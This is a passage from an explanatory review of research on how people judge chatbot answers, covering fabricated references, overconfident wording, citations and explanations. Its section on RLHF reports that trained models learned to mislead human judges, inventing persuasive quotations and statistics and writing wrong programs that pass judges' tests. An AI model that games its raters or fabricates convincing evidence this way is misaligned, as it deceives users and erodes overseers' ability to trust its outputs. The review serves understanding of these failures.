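The best version of the classifier reached an AUC (area under the curve) of 0.876. This means that, given one failed and one passed reference picked at random, it would rate the failed one as more suspicious about 88% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. When it had to label references one at a time, 79% of its labels were right, compared with the 58% it would have got by calling every reference real.

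Failed references listed fewer authors than those that passed, 1.81 on average against 2.07, and only 5% of them contained "et al.", compared with 22% of those that passed. A reader could in principle treat a missing "et al." as a warning sign, since these figures imply that about 47% of references without it failed, compared with about 14% of those with it. But a reader who distrusted every reference without "et al." would also reject more than three quarters of the real ones in the audit.

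The most useful single feature, the year, had an AUC of only 0.619. Adding up the features with fixed weights raised this to only 0.726, so much of the classifier's success came from combinations of weak clues, which nobody could weigh up while reading. The classifier also worked less well on models that weren't in its training data, with an average AUC of 0.834 and an AUC of 0.672 for Kimi K2.5.

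Even these results may overstate how well the method works. The labels came from the matching score, which partly depends on the authors, so a real paper with an incomplete author list was more likely to count as failed. The references that models copied from supplied lists may also have had a recognisable format. In either case, the classifier would have learned features of the audit as well as signs of fabrication.

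Comparing several answers helps show which references are real, but a reader with only one answer can't make that comparison. The databases confirmed 16.5% of the titles that only one model gave and 95.6% of those that three or more gave. Similarly, when the same model answered a prompt three times, the databases confirmed 28.6% of the references that appeared in one attempt and 88.9% of those that appeared in at least two. The supplied lists probably inflate the figures for agreement here too, since models choosing from the same list will often choose the same real papers. Agreement is still evidence that a reference is real, because a real paper gives separate attempts something in common to reproduce.

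### Similar wording, different truth

Prose has even fewer separate parts to check than a reference. Marín (2026), in *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucination in LLMs*, studied how well software can identify a false answer without a document to check it against.

The study uses sentence encoders, programs that turn a text into a list of numbers that act as the coordinates of a point in space. Training places texts with related words and subjects near each other, whether or not they are true. For example, "Sydney" and "Canberra" end up close together as answers to "What is the capital of Australia?"

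Marín gave four encoders questions, each with one true and one false answer, and counted a success when an encoder placed the true answer closer to the question. Guessing would succeed half the time. The encoders succeeded on 88% to 97% of 500 pairs from HaluEval, a common test set whose false answers ChatGPT wrote on request.

For a harder test, Marín wrote 212 questions in areas such as medicine, finance, law and programming. Someone without expertise answered them from memory, writing whatever came to mind when they didn't know. The true and false answers were similar in length. The encoders succeeded on only 69% to 78% of these pairs. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote plausible false answers to the same questions, the range was 73% to 76%.

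The new false answers were harder to detect because they were much closer to the true ones. Cosine similarity measures how nearly the embeddings of two texts point in the same direction, with 1 meaning exactly the same. The average similarity between true and false answers was 0.10 to 0.78 in HaluEval, depending on the encoder, compared with 0.72 to 0.92 for the answers written from memory and 0.86 to 0.96 for Claude's.

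One question concerned GROUP BY, a command in the database language SQL that collects rows sharing a value. The false answer described it as dividing a query among several machines. Like a correct answer, it included the command's name, a mechanism and when to use it. The success rate was 57%, close to guessing, in technical areas where answers follow a set pattern like this, and 88% in areas where they explain how something in the world works. Asked how the gene-editing tool CRISPR works, for example, the writer described the repair of misfolded proteins, and terms from that neighbouring subject made the answer less like the correct one. References follow an even more rigid pattern than explanations of SQL, which may be why the wording of fabricated ones shows so little sign that they are false.

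Marín thinks HaluEval's false answers are easy to detect because they show traces of the instruction to write something false. But Claude received a similar instruction, and its answers were about as hard to detect as the human ones. Differences in length or style between HaluEval's true and false answers might explain more. Either way, a high score on HaluEval is weak evidence of how well a detector will do on convincing falsehoods.

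The 212 false answers all came from one English speaker, so other people's might be easier or harder to detect. The test was also easier than a reader's task in one respect, because the encoders always had the true answer for comparison, whereas a reader has only one answer and doesn't know whether it is true.

Popular misconceptions were harder still. TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions, pairs each true answer with a false one that many people believe. The encoder's measure of closeness had an AUC of 0.365 on these pairs, so the false answer was usually closer. A classifier trained on the set's own answers reached 0.731. Marín attributes this to style, because the true answers in TruthfulQA are longer and more hedged than the misconceptions.

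### How sure an answer sounds

If models' verbal confidence (how sure their wording sounds) were well calibrated, they would hedge more when they were more likely to be wrong, and hedging would be a useful clue.

In *Relying on the Unreliable*, Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024) measured how often nine GPT, Llama 2 and Claude models available in 2023 expressed certainty or doubt when answering 284 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects. When simply asked the question, the models did so in no more than about 5% of their answers.

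They then tried dozens of prompts that asked the models to say how sure they were or to explain their reasoning. With these prompts, 20% of answers expressed certainty and 14% expressed doubt. Of the answers that expressed certainty, 47% were wrong, compared with 68% of those that expressed doubt. Random guessing would have been wrong 75% of the time. The wording therefore carried some information, but an answer that expressed certainty was only slightly more likely to be right than wrong.

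These models are outdated, so the 47% shouldn't be applied to current ones. In AA-Omniscience, a more recent test, about 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong even though it was told to answer only if confident. The test measures whether a model chooses to answer, not how sure the answer sounds, but it shows that the best current models still misjudge when to answer.

*Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, published by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact in October 2026, examines the wording of chatbots' answers more directly. Full Fact asked leading chatbots the same questions every day for ten weeks. Its staff assessed repeated answers to 22 of them, on matters ranging from simple facts to voter ID and support for asylum seekers. They considered whether the answers were accurate, consistent, balanced, up to date and transparent. Transparency includes whether a chatbot communicates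 uncertainty and attributes its claims to good sources.

Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the central falsehood behind the sensitive questions. The faults Full Fact found would be easy to miss. Some chatbots presented outdated information as current, and several stated a rule that applies in one part of the United Kingdom as though it applied everywhere. A sentence like that may come from a genuine government page, and the error is a missing qualification. Including it would have made the answer more accurate but also made it sound less confident.

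Most of these are factual errors with a real source behind them, not fabrications. Twenty-two questions are also too few to estimate how often chatbots go wrong in general. With both kinds of error, a chatbot can give a wrong answer one day and a right one the next, and someone who asks only once can't see that the answer changes.

### What approval rewards

Some of the confident tone comes from post-training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and a reward model learns to predict which answer they would prefer. Developers then train the assistant to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. Zhou and colleagues found that models in the GPT and Llama 2 families expressed doubt more often than certainty before RLHF, and the reverse after it.

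They also tested a public reward model on answers to questions about capital cities, changing only the opening words. A plain opening such as "It's" scored 4.03 on average, an expression of certainty 0.82, and an expression of doubt −1.86. This reward model therefore favoured answers that didn't mention confidence, even over those that expressed certainty, and strongly penalised doubt.

The human preferences behind such scores were less one-sided. In the data used to train the reward model, expressions of doubt appeared in 4.47% of the answers people chose and 5.02% of those they rejected. Hedged answers may also have been worse in other ways, which could explain part of this small gap. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding more expressions of uncertainty to the training data and making the people who compare answers aware of the bias.

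A larger problem arises when the people rating the answers cannot tell which one is correct, because training then rewards whatever looks correct to them. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this makes wrong answers more convincing.

In the first task, Wen and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 to read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, choose between two answers to a question about it, and argue for its choice. They used two reward models, one trained on people's judgements of similar arguments and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' replies. In the second task, a 7-billion-parameter coding model wrote programs and earned a reward if they passed two simple tests. This imitated the judges, who in a pilot study had mostly checked programs with a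 few simple tests.

Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each argument, with the passage in front of them. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to judge each program. The judges earned more for correct decisions, and Wen and colleagues did not tell them which version of a model had produced the output.

| Task and source of reward | Wrong outputs judged correct, before → after RLHF | All judgements that were mistaken, before → after RLHF |
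|---|---|---|
| Questions, judgements of similar arguments | 41.0% → 65.1% | 42.9% → 58.5% |
| Questions, Chatbot Arena preferences | 46.7% → 70.2% | 40.8% → 48.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | 29.6% → 47.9% | 31.3% → 45.7% |

The share of outputs that judges approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, but the models hardly became more accurate. With the first reward model, the judges did worse than a coin toss.

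The middle column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. Each question about a passage had two possible answers, so both versions must have chosen the same wrong one. The judges therefore accepted the same error more often because the argument for it had improved.

Wen and colleagues found that the models invented evidence both before and after RLHF, but the evidence went from sometimes nonsensical or irrelevant to more persuasive. One question was about the effect of redirecting money to open-access journals, which are free to read. Before RLHF, the model argued for the wrong answer in general terms. Afterwards, it supported the same answer with what looked like quotations, with named researchers and exact sums of money. Wen and colleagues class these statistics as fabricated, but the judge agreed with the answer and gave the statistics as a reason.

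After RLHF, the models also contradicted themselves less and made subtler reasoning mistakes. Their incorrect programs were harder to read and often passed every test a judge devised, whereas incorrect programs from before RLHF usually failed the first test.

In each of the three set-ups, at least 71% of the judges made more mistakes after RLHF than before, so a few gullible judges can't explain the result. Lack of effort doesn't explain it either, because the judges used the full three minutes on arguments from both versions of the model and spent slightly longer on programs from the later version.

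Reading 5,000 tokens takes most people about a quarter of an hour, so the time limit let the judges check only part of each passage. They might have caught more of the invented quotations with more time to search the text. The models were also small by current standards, so the experiment shows that RLHF can have this effect but not how large the effect is in today's assistants.

Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for being correct. These models became more accurate, and when they were wrong, they misled the judges far less often. This suggests that rewarding what looks correct causes the problem, and that better rewards would reduce it. But rewarding correctness requires a way to check answers. Multiple-choice questions have answer keys and programs have tests, but for a reference to an obscure paper, somebody has to look the paper up. A rater who doesn't may prefer an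 invented reference to an honest "I don't know".

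## How readers decide whether to believe an answer

People usually ask a question because they don't know the answer, so they can rarely check a reply against what they already know. They could look up the answer elsewhere, but people use a chatbot to avoid that work. Much of the time, they judge the reply by how it reads and where it came from.

Readers treat other people's statements, which philosophers call "testimony", in much the same way. Magnus (2025), in *On trusting chatbots*, gives the example of a student who mentions being from Vermont. Magnus believes it, taking for granted that the student knows and is sincere.

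### The assumption of grounds

Someone who states a fact normally implies that they have grounds for it. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms*, philosophers such as G. E. Moore argued that people who assert something represent themselves as knowing it, even if they never mention knowledge. Suppose a neighbour says that the village library opened in May, but she picked the month at random. Her listeners can fairly object, even if the library did open in May.

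In *Experimental Work on the Norms of Assertion*, Turri reviews evidence from philosophy, cognitive science and the life sciences, and concludes that assertions should express knowledge. A speaker who guesses breaks this rule and also the weaker one proposed by other philosophers, which requires only a justified belief.

A language model can produce a claim without having any grounds for it. Magnus argues that trusting a speaker means relying on their competence and sincerity, and that both depend on having beliefs, which chatbots don't have in the usual sense. In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn are more willing to count some chatbots as making assertions. They require that a system's output has the function of describing things and that the people the system deals with can sanction it. They argue that a model with only pretraining doesn't meet the first requirement, but that some models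 trained further for correctness can. *Chatting with Bots* (2024) reviews objections to views like theirs, including the demand that a speaker understand the rules of assertion or intend to follow them.

This dispute makes little practical difference to a reader, because the sentence looks the same whichever side is right. HERA's *NIHAI*, a European research project, lists papers in preparation on experiments testing whether people hold chatbots to the same standard as human speakers.

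The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* describes a long argument among philosophers about when a listener may believe a stranger. Non-reductionists think people may believe what they hear unless something counts against it. This view fits the case of a traveller who asks a passer-by for directions and seems justified in following them. Reductionists think a listener needs positive reasons to consider the speaker reliable, which would explain why someone who believes an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website seems gullible.

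Both positions lead to the same practical problem with a chatbot. Knowing that models sometimes fabricate is a reason for doubt, but it applies equally to every sentence, so it doesn't show which ones to reject. To sort them, readers need some feature that is more common in true sentences than in false ones.

### How well readers can tell

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) measured how well people judge a model's answers from its explanations alone. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in January 2025 (UC Irvine, 2025).

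The 301 participants each saw 40 questions with a model's answers and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on ten academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions.

The researchers also extracted each model's internal confidence, which participants never saw. For multiple-choice questions, this was the probability the model gave to its chosen option relative to the others. For trivia, they asked the model whether its proposed answer was true and recorded the probability it gave to "true". In the paper's illustration, the model's confidence in an answer is 0.46, while a reader who has seen only the explanation estimates it at 0.95.

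Steyvers and colleagues define two gaps. The calibration gap is the difference between how closely the reader's confidence and the model's confidence match the model's actual accuracy. They measure each by sorting answers into bins according to confidence and calculating the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/N) × |conf(Bₘ) − acc(Bₘ)|

Here |Bₘ| is the number of answers in bin m, N is the total number of answers, conf is the average confidence in the bin, and acc is the share of its answers that are correct. If readers are 90% sure of a group of answers and 60% of them are right, that group contributes an error of 0.30, weighted by its size. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, readers' error was about 0.29. For all three models, the model's error was much lower than the readers'.

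The discrimination gap is the difference in how well the two kinds of confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. That separation is measured by AUC, where guessing scores 0.5.

| Model and questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence | Discrimination gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.162 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.144 |
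| GPT-4o mini, trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 | 0.189 |

The models therefore had information about which answers were likely to be wrong, and little of it reached readers through the explanations.

The choice of questions may exaggerate readers' overconfidence. Steyvers and colleagues selected questions to cover a range of model confidence, so the set included many that were hard for the models. GPT-3.5 got 55% right and PaLM 2 got 50%, so participants who expected a chatbot's usual accuracy would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so poor at telling right answers from wrong ones.

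Participants also had little knowledge of their own to rely on. When they answered the multiple-choice questions themselves with the model's help, they agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they disagreed, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time.

### Length and confident wording

A person who knows little about a subject soon runs out of things to say, so a long explanation from a person is some evidence of knowledge. But a language model can write a long explanation whether or not its answer is right.

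In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues showed 179 of the participants explanations in nine versions, which combined three lengths with three levels of expressed confidence. A typical long explanation from GPT-3.5 had 115 words, and a typical short one had 34. The shortest explanations, at about nine words, stated only the answer and how sure the model was.

Readers were most confident in answers with long explanations, less confident in those with short ones, and least confident in those with none. The model had chosen its answer before writing any of the explanations, so their length could not affect its accuracy. The explanations also did not help readers spot wrong answers. Readers' AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with none, and a statistical comparison moderately favoured no difference between the two.

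Longer explanations contain more reasons, so the experiment can't show whether readers responded to the length or to the reasons. Steyvers and colleagues suspect that readers read the explanations shallowly, and point out that people find longer peer reviews more persuasive even when the extra length adds no information.

One of their examples shows why a technical reason is weak evidence for a reader who can't assess it. GPT-3.5 was asked what two carts have in common after a moving one hits a stationary one and they stick together. It correctly chose velocity, but its short, confident explanation was that velocity is conserved in collisions, which is false. Momentum is the conserved quantity. A physics student would probably notice the error, but to someone else the explanation sounds like a valid reason.

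Confident wording also had a strong effect. Readers thought answers were most likely to be right when they began "I am sure", less likely when they began "I am somewhat sure", and least likely when they began "I am not sure". The researchers had told the models which wording to use regardless of whether the answer was right, so the difference came from the wording.

Readers can reasonably consider phrases that express confidence or doubt when speakers use them honestly. The weakness is in the models, because training pushes them towards sounding confident even when they are wrong.

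The experiments by Steyvers and colleagues used older models and short factual questions, and the models' wrong answers included many kinds of error, not only fabrications. The experiments are better evidence about how people read explanations than about how often current models mislead people.

### Ease of reading and visible reasoning

An explanation that is easy to follow gives readers a sense of understanding, which they may take as a sign that the answer is right. *ReTrace* (2025) presents software that turns a model's reasoning trace, the text it generates before answering, into diagrams. In a small test, most participants who commented on trust linked it to understanding. One said that confidence "comes from understanding how it got this result". Some became more doubtful when they saw repeated hesitation and self-checking in the model's reasoning.

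The diagrams did not make people's judgements more accurate. People were right in 17 of 18 cases with the plain trace, and in 16 and 17 with the two kinds of diagram. But the questions were easy to verify, so there was almost no room for improvement.

In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave high-school graduates mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for India's leading engineering colleges. They chose problems whose answers the participants would struggle to verify. Each participant judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgement. There were five groups of 25 people. The table covers four of the groups, and the fifth saw arguments for and against each answer.

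| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Explanation arguing for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations persuade people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures for traces suggest otherwise. People who saw a trace accepted many more right answers and no more wrong ones, so the trace seems to have helped somewhat. People who saw a one-sided explanation accepted more wrong answers, but the difference was only about four in every hundred judgements, which could easily be chance in groups of this size.

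When participants found a trace helpful for understanding how the model reached its answer, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, although half of all the answers in the study were wrong. Their judgements were correct in 56% of these cases, compared with 67% when they found the trace unhelpful. A clear trace may have persuaded them, or they may have called a trace helpful because they already agreed with the answer.

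*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) tested people's trust in a model when its reasoning contained deliberate flaws, and found that whether they agreed with the model's answer influenced their trust most. People who noticed a flaw trusted the model much less, but those who missed it trusted the model almost as much as if the reasoning had been sound.

*Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026) cites earlier research in which highlighting parts of a model's reasoning to make it easier to scan helped users recognise correct answers, but could also make incorrect ones persuasive.

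A friendly or satisfying tone may work in a similar way. Participants rated the one-sided explanations helpful 83% of the time, more often than the traces, and Palod and colleagues suggest tone as one reason. They didn't vary tone separately, so this is a guess.

### Specific detail

A date, a name or a sum of money suggests that the writer consulted a record. But each added detail is another chance to be wrong. If a sentence contains four independent details and each has a 90% chance of being right, the whole sentence has a 66% chance of being right. Readers who take detail as a sign of knowledge may therefore become more confident as the statement becomes less likely to be entirely true.

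In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, invented statistics won over a judge, which shows that detail can persuade a reader. But training had also changed other features of the model's arguments, so we can't tell from this case how much detail contributes on its own.

Details can also expose a fabrication if they conflict with something the reader knows. Magnus asked ChatGPT about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, an idea in the philosophy of science, and it replied that the thesis was named after William James, Karl Popper and C. I. Lewis. A reader who knows no philosophy can still see that two of the names are wrong. In other replies, ChatGPT credited the thesis to people named James, Rudner and Douglas, which might sound plausible to a newcomer even when the replies were wrong.

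Magnus concludes that readers can use plausibility to reject a chatbot's claims but not to accept them. A plausible claim from a person may be worth believing because people usually indicate when they are guessing. A chatbot may present a guess in the same way as a well-supported fact.

### Citations that nobody follows

A citation shows readers where they can check a claim, and it implies that the writer has already looked there. It can reassure readers even if they don't open the source.

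Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, tested how citations affect trust with 303 people, who each asked ten questions of their own choice. GPT-4 answered in at most three sentences, with zero, one or five citations. Some participants received links that a Google search had found for the answer, while others received random links from earlier participants' questions. Everyone rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10.

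The average trust rating was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five citations was not significant, and the increase over no citations was small compared with the variation between ratings.

Ding and colleagues' regression only weakly supports their report that citations increased trust even when they were random. Relevant links raised ratings by an estimated 0.39 points, and random links scored an estimated 0.27 points lower than relevant ones, which puts random links only 0.13 points ahead of no links. The two estimates each have a standard error of about 0.09, so an advantage that small could be due to chance.

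The lower rating for random links is hard to explain. Each citation appeared as a small numeral, and participants could see the web address only by moving the mouse over it. They did so for 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or about 10%. If seeing an irrelevant address were the only cause, ratings of those answers would have had to fall by nearly three points to lower the average by 0.27. But answers whose random links participants inspected still averaged 7.55. Some of the gap probably comes from chance differences between groups, because each person rated ten answers and the analysis treats every rating as independent.

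Ding and colleagues count hovering over a citation as checking it, which is much less than opening the page and reading it. People gave lower trust ratings to the answers they checked. The researchers interpret this correlation through the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. On that reading, people checked because they already had doubts. Seeing the address of a random link may also have caused some of the doubt. When participants checked random links, they rated the answers no higher than answers without citations, but their trust in later answers did not fall.

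A larger experiment gives better evidence that invalid references reassure readers as much as valid ones. For *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) recruited 4,927 people to represent US adults. Participants read answers from Google's AI Overviews to nine questions, on topics such as gun control, inflation and vaccines. They rated the answers on five qualities, including accuracy and completeness, and said whether they would share them with a friend.

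Li and Aral found that adding references to AI answers increased both trust and willingness to share. They randomly varied whether the references were valid or were invented, broken or otherwise invalid, and this made no detectable difference. Participants could click on the links, and those who saw references clicked more and spent longer on the results than those who saw the same answers without them.

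References significantly increased trust on only three of the nine topics: inflation, civilian oversight of the police, and whether AI will replace jobs. Each single-topic comparison had less data than the overall one, so some of the other six topics may have had effects too small to detect. Li and Aral varied only the references, not the truth of the answers. Their experiment shows that an invented reference can make an answer more credible, but it doesn't measure how often such a reference makes people believe a false answer.

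Real sources may help readers. Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, but sources made them rely less on wrong ones. These results are compatible if references reassure most people but help those who read them, in which case a fabricated reference would only reassure, because there is no source to read.

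### A record of correct answers

Readers also judge a source by its past answers. Magnus describes how readers test a source on the part of a subject they already know, then trust it on the rest. This usually works when the source is a person, because it would be a coincidence if the person's reliability ended exactly where the reader's knowledge did.

People seem to generalise about language models as they do about other people. MIT's *Large language models don't behave like people* explains that someone whose friend is fussy about grammar will probably expect that friend to be good at constructing sentences too. Ashesh Rambachan, one of the researchers, says people form beliefs about language models in a similar way.

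The coincidence is much more likely for a language model. The facts that readers already know tend to be ones that many texts repeat, and Niimi's test of references suggests that models also learn those best. So a researcher who tests a model on the best-known papers in a field is testing it where it is strongest.

When Magnus asked ChatGPT directly about the James–Rudner–Douglas thesis, a label used in only a handful of papers, it replied that it had no information. The thesis is related to a much-discussed argument about inductive risk. When Magnus asked about inductive risk first, ChatGPT answered well but then wrote several paragraphs about the thesis that were often badly wrong. The earlier conversation may have prompted ChatGPT to invent the second answer, and the good first answer would have encouraged a reader to trust it.

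Even a fair test of a model needs more questions than most people will ask. On AA-Omniscience, 13% of Claude Fable 5.2's answers were wrong. At that rate, someone who checks five answers will find no mistakes about half the time, assuming errors are independent.

Finding a mistake doesn't always reduce people's trust. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a survey about users' experiences, 49% of respondents said that hallucinations had left their trust unchanged, 20% reported a small loss and 31% a large one. One person had become suspicious but used ChatGPT as much as before. Some respondents had not known about hallucinations until the survey showed them an example, so their answers may reflect a first reaction.

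Some participants said their trust depended on what was at stake. One said they would never trust ChatGPT on important and complex questions, especially outside their own knowledge. That is sensible, but these are self-reports, and people may act differently when an answer looks convincing.

### Distrust and expertise

Li and Aral found that, on average, people trusted text less and were less willing to share it when it was labelled as AI output than when the same text was labelled as ordinary search results. The result for trust is somewhat fragile, because it didn't hold in a check that compared it with what random reassignment of participants would produce. The result for sharing did hold in that check.

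Trusting every answer a little less can correct readers' overconfidence without making them better at spotting errors. If a reader subtracts ten percentage points from their confidence in every answer, their average confidence may come closer to the model's real accuracy. But the answers keep the same order when ranked by confidence, so the reader's AUC doesn't change. In Steyvers and colleagues' terms, the calibration gap may shrink while the discrimination gap stays the same.

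Trust in the AI-labelled answers was higher among people with college degrees, people who had worked in technology and people who often used AI. References, however, raised trust more among people without degrees and people outside technology. People with more education or experience with AI therefore aren't consistently more cautious.

Other people's approval can also offset distrust. Li and Aral showed people invented figures for the share of users who had found an answer helpful, either 65% to 95% or 5% to 35%. People trusted answers more when the figures were high, even though the figures gave no information about whether the answers were true.

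Knowledge of the particular question is more useful. In the study by Palod and colleagues, some participants claimed to know the answer to a problem immediately and gave it before seeing the model's. When they then saw the model's answer without an explanation, they correctly judged whether it was right 80% of the time. Participants who also saw no explanation but could not solve the problem judged correctly 47% of the time. People who know the answer don't need cues, so this difference is expected, though the groups were small.

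Feeling knowledgeable about a subject helped much less in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues. With GPT-3.5, people who rated their expertise in a topic above 50% had an AUC of 0.600, compared with 0.579 for everyone else, and there was no evidence of a real difference. A reader can know a field well without knowing whether a particular paper exists.

### When there is no text to compare

Length, confident wording and clear reasoning can make any answer more credible, whether or not it is accurate. Readers can check a misleading summary against the document they supplied, but they have no text at hand for checking an extrinsic hallucination.

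A genuine citation gives the reader a source to compare with the answer. A reader who opens the source can spot a false description of it, just as they could spot an error in a summary of a text they had in front of them. A fabricated citation looks equally easy to check, and the reader learns otherwise only by trying to find the work.

Readers who have the text to check an answer against may still accept a wrong one if the text takes too long to read. In the experiment by Wen and colleagues, judges had the passage but no time to read it all, and they accepted most of the wrong answers from the model trained with RLHF. Steyvers and colleagues, by contrast, told participants in their trivia experiments not to look anything up. The two studies used very different tasks and models, so comparing them can't show how much a missing text contributes to belief. A direct test would give two groups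 the same false statement in the same words, and give only one group a short document that contradicts it.

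## How often people miss fabrications in experiments

A reader who rejects everything a chatbot writes will never accept a fabrication, but will also reject every true statement. To find out whether people can tell the two apart, researchers need both the hit rate, which is the share of fabricated items that readers flag, and the false-alarm rate, which is the share of genuine items that they flag.

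### Hits and false alarms

Suppose a reader judges 100 items, of which 20 are fabrications. She flags 12 of the fabrications and 16 of the 80 genuine items, so her hit rate is 60% and her false-alarm rate is 20%. She accepts the other 72 items, and 8 of those (11%) are fabrications.

Suppose the model improves, so that only 20 of 1,000 items are fabrications. If the reader judges as well as before, she again catches 12 and misses 8, but she also flags 196 of the 980 genuine items. Only 12 of her 208 suspicions are then justified, or about one in 17, compared with 12 of 28 with the old model. Looking things up will seem less worthwhile to her, although each fabrication she accepts can do as much harm as before.

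Having both rates also makes it possible to separate a reader's skill from her general level of suspicion. A more suspicious reader flags more of everything, which raises both rates. Psychologists measure skill as sensitivity:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a share into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Someone who flags fabrications and genuine items equally often has a d′ of 0. The reader in the example has a d′ of 0.25 − (−0.84), or about 1.1, with either model.

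Most experiments on people using language models don't measure how often they miss fabrications. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed 18 experiments and distinguished scepticism (realising that an answer may need checking), verification (checking it) and reliance (letting it affect a decision). A person can doubt an answer and still act on it, or reject it without finding the error. Nearly all the experiments measured reliance, but only six examined verification and two scepticism. Just one, by Pak and colleagues, reported sensitivity.

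### Invented details in ordinary answers

In *Fakes of Varying Shades*, Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024) tested whether people notice invented details. They chose 54 questions from TruthfulQA, leaving out topics such as politics and religion, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each: one correct, one with a subtle fabrication (a "minor hallucination") and one with obvious fabrications (a "major hallucination"). For one question, the correct answer was white. The minor hallucination changed it to pale violet, and the major one changed it to neon green and added that space agencies had kept this secret.

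In January 2024, 419 American adults each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated their accuracy from 1 ("completely inaccurate") to 5 ("completely accurate"). About half of the participants saw a warning with every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about people, places or facts. A hallucination counted as detected if a participant rated it 1 or 2.

| | No warning | Warning |
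|---|---|---|
| Minor hallucinations detected | 25% | 32% |
| Major hallucinations detected | 48% | 57% |
| Average rating, genuine answers | 3.98 | 4.00 |
| Average rating, minor hallucinations | 3.29 | 3.13 |
| Average rating, major hallucinations | 2.56 | 2.30 |

Without a warning, participants missed three quarters of the subtle fabrications and about half of the obvious ones. A rating of 3, "unsure", also counted as a miss, so participants may not have believed every fabrication they missed.

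Nahar and colleagues compare the detection rates with a chance level of 40%, because someone choosing ratings at random would pick 1 or 2 two times in five. But that person would also flag 40% of the genuine answers, so the false-alarm rate, the share of genuine answers that participants flagged, is a better comparison. It is at most 28%, because participants rated 72% of genuine answers as accurate and may have been unsure about some of the others. Participants detected only 25% of subtle fabrications, so they may have flagged these only a little more often than genuine answers, though the average ratings show that they noticed some difference.

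The warning raised detection by 6 percentage points for minor hallucinations and 9 for major ones. Ratings of genuine answers hardly changed, though they should have fallen if the warning had only made people more suspicious. People who saw the warning also clicked "dislike" more often on hallucinated answers, but they were no less likely to click "like" or "share".

Such a warning may do less for people busy with another task. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment by Kıyak and colleagues in which medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses. The standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how they took its advice. Nahar and colleagues, by contrast, had asked participants to judge accuracy, so the warning applied directly to their task.

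When participants explained why they judged answers to be hallucinated, 71% mentioned claims they couldn't verify, 58% logical errors and 58% a lack of common sense. A small change to an otherwise correct answer involves no faulty logic and may seem sensible, which could explain why people missed so many of the minor hallucinations.

GPT-3.5 wrote these fabrications on request, in a game that Nahar and colleagues devised to get around the model's training against falsehoods. Mistakes that a model makes when asked to answer correctly might be harder or easier to notice.

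### Readers who can search

Participants in that experiment saw only the answers. Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, tested whether web search helps. They gave 560 American adults nine answers each, written by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1, with the same three levels of accuracy. One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the top three Google results for each question. A third had to run a search themselves, using a suggested query they could change, and upload a screenshot of the results.

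| Average accuracy rating (1 to 5) | No search results | Results supplied | Own search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine answers | 3.98 | 3.99 | 4.16 |
| Minor hallucinations | 3.66 | 3.37 | 3.42 |
| Major hallucinations | 3.01 | 2.65 | 2.63 |

Search results helped people distinguish genuine answers from minor hallucinations. The gap between their ratings of the two grew from 0.32 points without results to 0.62 with supplied results and 0.74 when people searched for themselves. Only people who ran their own search rated genuine answers higher than people without results did. They were also the most confident in their judgements overall.

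People who had just searched still gave minor hallucinations an average rating of 3.42, on the "accurate" side of the scale, even though about 91% of the search results contained at least one correct answer. Some may have checked only whether the results generally agreed with the answer. A minor hallucination would pass that check because most of it is true.

The experiment also required everyone in the third group to search. When Ding and colleagues let participants decide whether to check, participants hovered over a citation in only about 10% of the answers that had one.

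Without search results, people rated the hallucinations in this experiment as more credible than those in the 2024 one. The average rating rose from 3.29 to 3.66 for minor hallucinations and from 2.56 to 3.01 for major ones. Genuine answers averaged 3.98 in both experiments. Newer models may write more convincing falsehoods, but Nahar and colleagues also used different prompts to produce them, which could also explain the higher ratings.

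### Bad medical answers

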